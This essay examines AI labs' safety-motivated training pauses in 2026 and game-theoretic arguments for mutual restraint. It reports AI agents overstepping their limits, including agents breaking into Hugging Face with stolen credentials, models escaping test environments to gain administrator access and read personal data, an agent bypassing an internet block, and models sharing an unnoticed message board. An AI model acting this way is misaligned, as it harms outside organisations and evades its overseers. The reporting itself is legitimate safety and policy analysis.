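Anthropic made its longest known delay to a model that year just after it gave up the obligation to make such delays. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's statement that the company held Mythos back for four months for safety. The delay lasted from February to June, and Tech Trenches quotes his estimate that it probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

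Over the summer, AI companies disclosed a series of break-ins by their own agents, listed by date in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its agents had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, models that OpenAI was training had had access to a shared message board for months, which OpenAI noticed only after the attack. On 30 July Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations. Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August. On 18 September Google admitted that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May.

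Anthropic described further cases in October, in the filing for its stock-market listing. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, four models had got out of their test environments in sessions of 10 to 34 hours, because an error had left the tests connected to the internet. One model, which kept trying to complete an impossible task, found a stored password, gained administrator access to another organisation's system and read someone's personal data. Anthropic suspended some of its hacking tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It had earlier told Congress that such incidents came from misconfigured tests and were not evidence of misaligned goals, but it later retreated from that claim. Misconfiguration explains how an agent could reach the internet, but it doesn't explain why the agent broke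 into computers there.

OpenAI paused training twice. *Path to Astra* reports that in August it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, and held its largest planned run until 28 August. Then, on 20 September, an agent in training got round a block on internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. OpenAI set no date for resuming and said it would first need to be confident in its new safeguards.

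On 28 September OpenAI also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after its researchers raised safety concerns. By early December, thezvi's *AI #197* was calling GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model, so customers had a successor at most about two months after GPT-6.1 Astra was due.

Anthropic first disclosed its next delay in an October filing, telling investors that it had put off pretraining a new model by more than a month to protect the weights against theft. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model acquires its general abilities. Anthropic warned that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. On 30 November Amodei announced that pretraining had moved from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if safety work fell short,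 according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 technical employees from capability work to alignment and related projects. It held back the general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse. But smaller-scale research continued during the delay, and Amodei admitted that this would make up some of the lost time (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026).

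### What the delays put at risk

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leads are so short. He estimated that the top American companies are usually a few months apart at most, and that they are six to 12 months ahead of Chinese companies. The table compares each delay with leads of that size, assuming that every day of delay shortens the lead by a day.

| What stopped | For how long | Share of a 3-month lead | Share of a 6-month lead | Share of a 12-month lead |
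|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wider release of Mythos | 4 months | 133% | 67% | 33% |
| OpenAI's training in August | 2 weeks | 15% | 8% | 4% |
| Release of an improved Astra | Up to 2 months | 67% | 33% | 17% |
| Anthropic's next pretraining run | At least 6 weeks | 46% | 23% | 12% |

Only the Mythos delay was long enough to use up a three-month lead over China. The other delays were shorter, but they could still lose significant ground to a close American rival. Google was not slowing down, and Freedom Bunker reports that the company released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

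The table overstates the loss when other work continues, but a day of frontier research now achieves more than it used to. METR found that research at Anthropic moves twice as fast as it did a year ago. If a rival has sped up as much, it can do in six weeks what took three months a year ago.

The direct financial cost of the six-week delay looks small. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, or about $7.7 billion for six weeks. If the new model would have raised sales by a tenth, the delay costs about $770 million. Anthropic had $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. Falling behind could cost far more, because customers who leave may not return. The shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of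 the delay.

Outsiders also can't be sure how much Anthropic gave up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suspected that the company had just finished pretraining several models and would have spent the time refining them anyway. This is plausible, because METR had reported that three unreleased models finished training between July and October. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. The filing is better evidence that the pause was real, since a false statement to investors carries legal risk, but it doesn't establish that Anthropic would otherwise have used its computers to train the new model.

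### When mutual restraint is stable

People often describe the AI race as a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each side does better by competing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither competed. If that is right, restraint is hopeless without an enforceable agreement. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) tests the comparison with a simple model.

Two companies each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement (RSI). Starting is worth 1 unit to the company that does it and nothing to the other, but it does expected damage r to both. Conitzer first assumes that the damage adds up, so two RSI projects do 2r to each company. The results for r = 0.75 are as follows, with the company's own result first and its rival's second.

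| Damage adds up, r = 0.75 | Rival starts | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Company starts | −0.5, −0.5 | 0.25, −0.75 |
| Company holds back | −0.75, 0.25 | 0, 0 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If the rival starts, the company loses 0.5 by starting and 0.75 by holding back. If the rival holds back, the company gains 0.25 by starting and nothing by holding back. Both companies therefore start, and both end up worse off than if both had held back.

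The dilemma exists only when r is between 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, both companies gain when both start. Above 1, a company's own project hurts it more than it helps, so neither should start, whatever the other does.

Conitzer then considers the case where the damage from two projects is not additive. Perhaps RSI always leads to catastrophe or never does, so a second project makes matters no worse. With r = 1.5, the results change.

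| Damage doesn't add up, r = 1.5 | Rival starts | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Company starts | −0.5, −0.5 | −0.5, −1.5 |
| Company holds back | −1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

If the rival holds back, the company should too, since starting would leave it 0.5 worse off. Mutual restraint is therefore stable without any enforcement. But if the rival starts, the company should also start, because the danger already exists and by starting it at least gets the benefit. Economists call this game a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them take part.

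Conitzer compares competing AI companies to two neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if the other didn't, but if one lights them every evening, the other gains nothing by sitting in the dark. He thinks the neighbours could end up in this absurd position out of habit, if they had always burned tiny candles and the shops suddenly sold only huge ones. AI companies are similarly used to pushing ahead.

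How much trust restraint requires follows from the same payoffs. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, a company that holds back expects to lose (1 − p)r, while one that starts gets 1 − r in either case. Holding back is better when

p > 1/r

With r = 1.5, the company must be more than two thirds sure that its rival will also hold back before restraint makes sense. If it believes the damage would be ten times the benefit, it needs only a 10 per cent chance that the rival will do so. Verification makes restraint more attractive by raising p, and evidence of danger does so by raising r.

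The real situation probably lies between these two versions, with a second project adding some damage but less than the first. A company whose rival has already started should compare the benefit of 1 only with the damage its project would add. If it believes its project would be safer than the rival's, this comparison will usually favour starting.

Disagreement about r is harder to deal with. A company that estimates r at 0.25 will start whatever its rival does. If each company that starts adds to the damage, a rival that estimates r at 1.5 will hold back but still suffer the damage the first company causes. If a second company would add no further damage, the rival will start too. In both cases at least one company goes ahead, even though the rival expects disaster.

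Geoffrey Irving, whom thezvi quotes in August, argued that the situation had become dangerous enough to justify a company stopping alone. He also thought this would make it easier for others to follow, which amounts to raising p. thezvi was not yet persuaded but had become less confident that Irving was wrong.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post gives the usual case for staying in the race. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 80 per cent if Anthropic builds very powerful AI first and 60 per cent if someone else does. If staying in gives Anthropic an even chance of being first, the overall chance of a good outcome rises from 60 to 70 per cent. But if Anthropic's presence also makes everyone hurry, and this lowers the original 80 and 60 per cent figures by ten points each, the overall chance falls back to 60 per cent. The argument therefore depends on how much a careful competitor speeds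 up the others, which nobody has measured.

Conitzer doubts that anyone understands the risks well enough to choose r. In October 2026 he joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which starting RSI would make sense. Suggestions ranged from fixing security flaws to preventing an AI from sending out space probes and taking over most of the universe. He concluded that the group's members were imagining quite different outcomes.

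### Building the brakes

In March 2026 Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, published a long essay on restraining AI capability. His main argument is that safety research takes time, even with AI's help, and that people may permanently lose control of AI if competition leaves too little time for that research before the next generation arrives. He says that opponents of restraint who accept that this could realistically happen are in effect planning to die if it does.

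He therefore wants people to develop the means to slow down now, so that they can use them if stronger evidence of danger appears. Employees of the leading laboratories took a similar position that summer in a letter known as "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not call for an immediate pause. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports that about 1,337 people signed the letter, including senior staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

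Carlsmith distinguishes "burning a lead", where a company uses its advantage to work on safety while staying in front, from dropping out of the race. A company can burn its lead without anyone else's consent, but only for as long as the lead lasts. A company that drops out can put everything into safety research and share it, but the companies still racing remain as dangerous as before. He therefore puts more weight on restraint by several parties together.

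He also thinks it is a mistake to assume that countries face a Prisoner's Dilemma. In his example, the chance of extinction is 50 per cent if your country rushes and wins, 60 per cent if the rival rushes and wins, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. Suppose a world led by your country is worth 1, a world led by the rival 0.5, and a shared world 0.75.

| | Rival rushes | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
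| Your country rushes and wins | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Your country holds back | 0.2 | 0.675 |

Restraint is again worthwhile if the rival also holds back. If a shared world is halfway in value between a world led by one's own side and a world led by the rival, holding back is better as long as the rival-led world is worth more than about 0.11. Only someone who considers the rival's victory nearly as bad as extinction should rush when the rival doesn't. The argument that democracies must win the race is therefore much stronger when the rival really is racing.

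Restraint can also do harm. Carlsmith worries most that an international body strong enough to stop AI development everywhere would hold enormous power, and that restraint could give ground to authoritarian governments. A badly designed slowdown could also provoke a backlash without making anyone safer. He still favours serious effort towards restraint, but rejects the view that safety researchers should give up technical work to campaign for it.

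An agreement would need a way to check that everyone kept to it. Carlsmith sees an advantage in frontier AI's dependence on large numbers of chips from a very specific supply chain. Countries could set up inspections like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, or even build data centres where the other side could attack them if the agreement collapsed. But he also wants safety research to continue during a slowdown, and that research needs the same chips, so inspectors would have to check how the chips were used as well as count them.

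In his September essay, Amodei proposed placing evaluators with the access of an employee inside each company, much as some bank supervisors work alongside a bank's staff. This was the first of three steps, followed by coordination among democratic countries and then with authoritarian ones. Only the first was within Anthropic's power. Some agreements between companies to slow down would be legally difficult without government help, and checking an authoritarian government's compliance would be even harder.

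### Whether a pause stores up a jump

Suppose a government bans larger training runs for two years, while each year algorithmic efficiency triples and the stock of chips doubles. The first run after the ban could then have 36 times the effective compute of the last one before it. People would have had no chance to study or adapt to systems in between. Carlsmith lists such an "overhang" among the ways a pause can backfire.

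Without the ban, companies would have reached the same level no later and perhaps sooner, so the jump removes intermediate steps but doesn't bring the danger forward. Regulators could restore those steps by raising the limit gradually. At these invented rates, if the limit doubled every three months, companies would need more than three and a half years to catch up, because algorithms and chips would keep improving meanwhile. Until then, anyone who broke the rules could leap ahead with a single run, so a larger backlog makes cheating more tempting.

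None of this is a serious objection to Anthropic's six-week delay, which is about a ninth of a year and at the same rates builds up only about 23 per cent. It matters more for the longer slowdown Amodei has in mind. He wrote in September that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time to work on alignment.

Amodei also argued that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time were too weak to show the behaviour that now worries people. He compared studying them to learning about human psychology from bacteria. This is a good reason not to pause too early, but it also supports part of the overhang argument, since researchers might learn more from the models that a pause prevents. The best time to pause would be when models are capable enough for researchers to learn from and still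 weak enough to contain. The Hugging Face attack suggests that this time has arrived. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could take over computers across the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

Häggström thinks the industry should respond to such a fear by stopping, not just slowing down. He compares it to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop the car rather than slow from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour. Amodei's case for pacing assumes that the dangers will become clearer while development continues.

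### Limited defenders and unlimited attackers

Restraint might also weaken the people who defend against AI. Security teams use the strongest models to find flaws before attackers do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) expects well-built AI to be among the best tools against AI that others build carelessly or misuse. If only careful developers stop, the defenders' tools fall behind the AI they have to counter.

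The size of the problem depends on how long defenders need. Suppose attackers get an ability six months after the leading laboratory, perhaps through an open-weight model that nobody can withdraw. If defenders need four months to repair the flaws it exposes, they have two months to spare. A six-week delay at the leading laboratory leaves them two weeks, and a three-month delay leaves them a month short. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, whom thezvi quotes, already thought there was little time to prepare for open-weight versions of Mythos.

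One reply is that attackers usually depend on the leading developer. If they get much of their ability by stealing its weights or training on its model's answers, they will slow down when it does, and more so if it uses the time to improve its security. Protecting the weights was one of the main reasons Anthropic gave for its delay. UA.News reports that the company also fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. A new model trained before those repairs might have helped attackers as well as defenders.

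A developer can also give defenders a finished model while withholding it from everyone else, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Pausing the next training run takes nothing away from those defenders today. These replies work for a short pause by a company with a lead. They fail against a rival that trains its own frontier models, because that rival can keep improving them however well others guard their weights. The AI Nanny was meant to solve this by stopping every rival, but that would concentrate power in the way Carlsmith fears.

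### Those who will not slow down

President Trump has said he will not stifle AI's growth, and the British government has declined to support a ban on superintelligence. Neither position rules out all coordination. Amodei welcomed the White House's steps towards an incident hotline with China, and the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommends measures similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators. But a hotline helps after something has gone wrong and does not limit anyone's training.

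Some companies openly pursue self-improving AI, which others want to delay. Conitzer mentions the start-up Recursive, which describes its goal as safe, self-improving superintelligence. Logan Kilpatrick of Google said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, and Google continued its releases through the autumn.

Anthropic and OpenAI also reject stopping for long on their own. thezvi interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that it will admit evaluators on its own but will pace frontier development only if the whole industry does. He also reports Anthropic's warning that it would lose to rivals if it failed to achieve recursive self-improvement. On the day Amodei's second essay came out, OpenAI announced that it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked every frontier laboratory to promise the same. Tech Trenches points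 out that the statement included no threshold, timetable or means of enforcement.

Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are too great to delay, and that people can build it safely. He expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible.

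thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds no explanation of how the company would discover this. He also thinks the American lead over China is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and that export controls on chips could help to preserve it. He would like Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every country. If the answer is no, as thezvi presumes, competition with China is not what decides the matter for Amodei, and an agreement that China kept would not change his mind.
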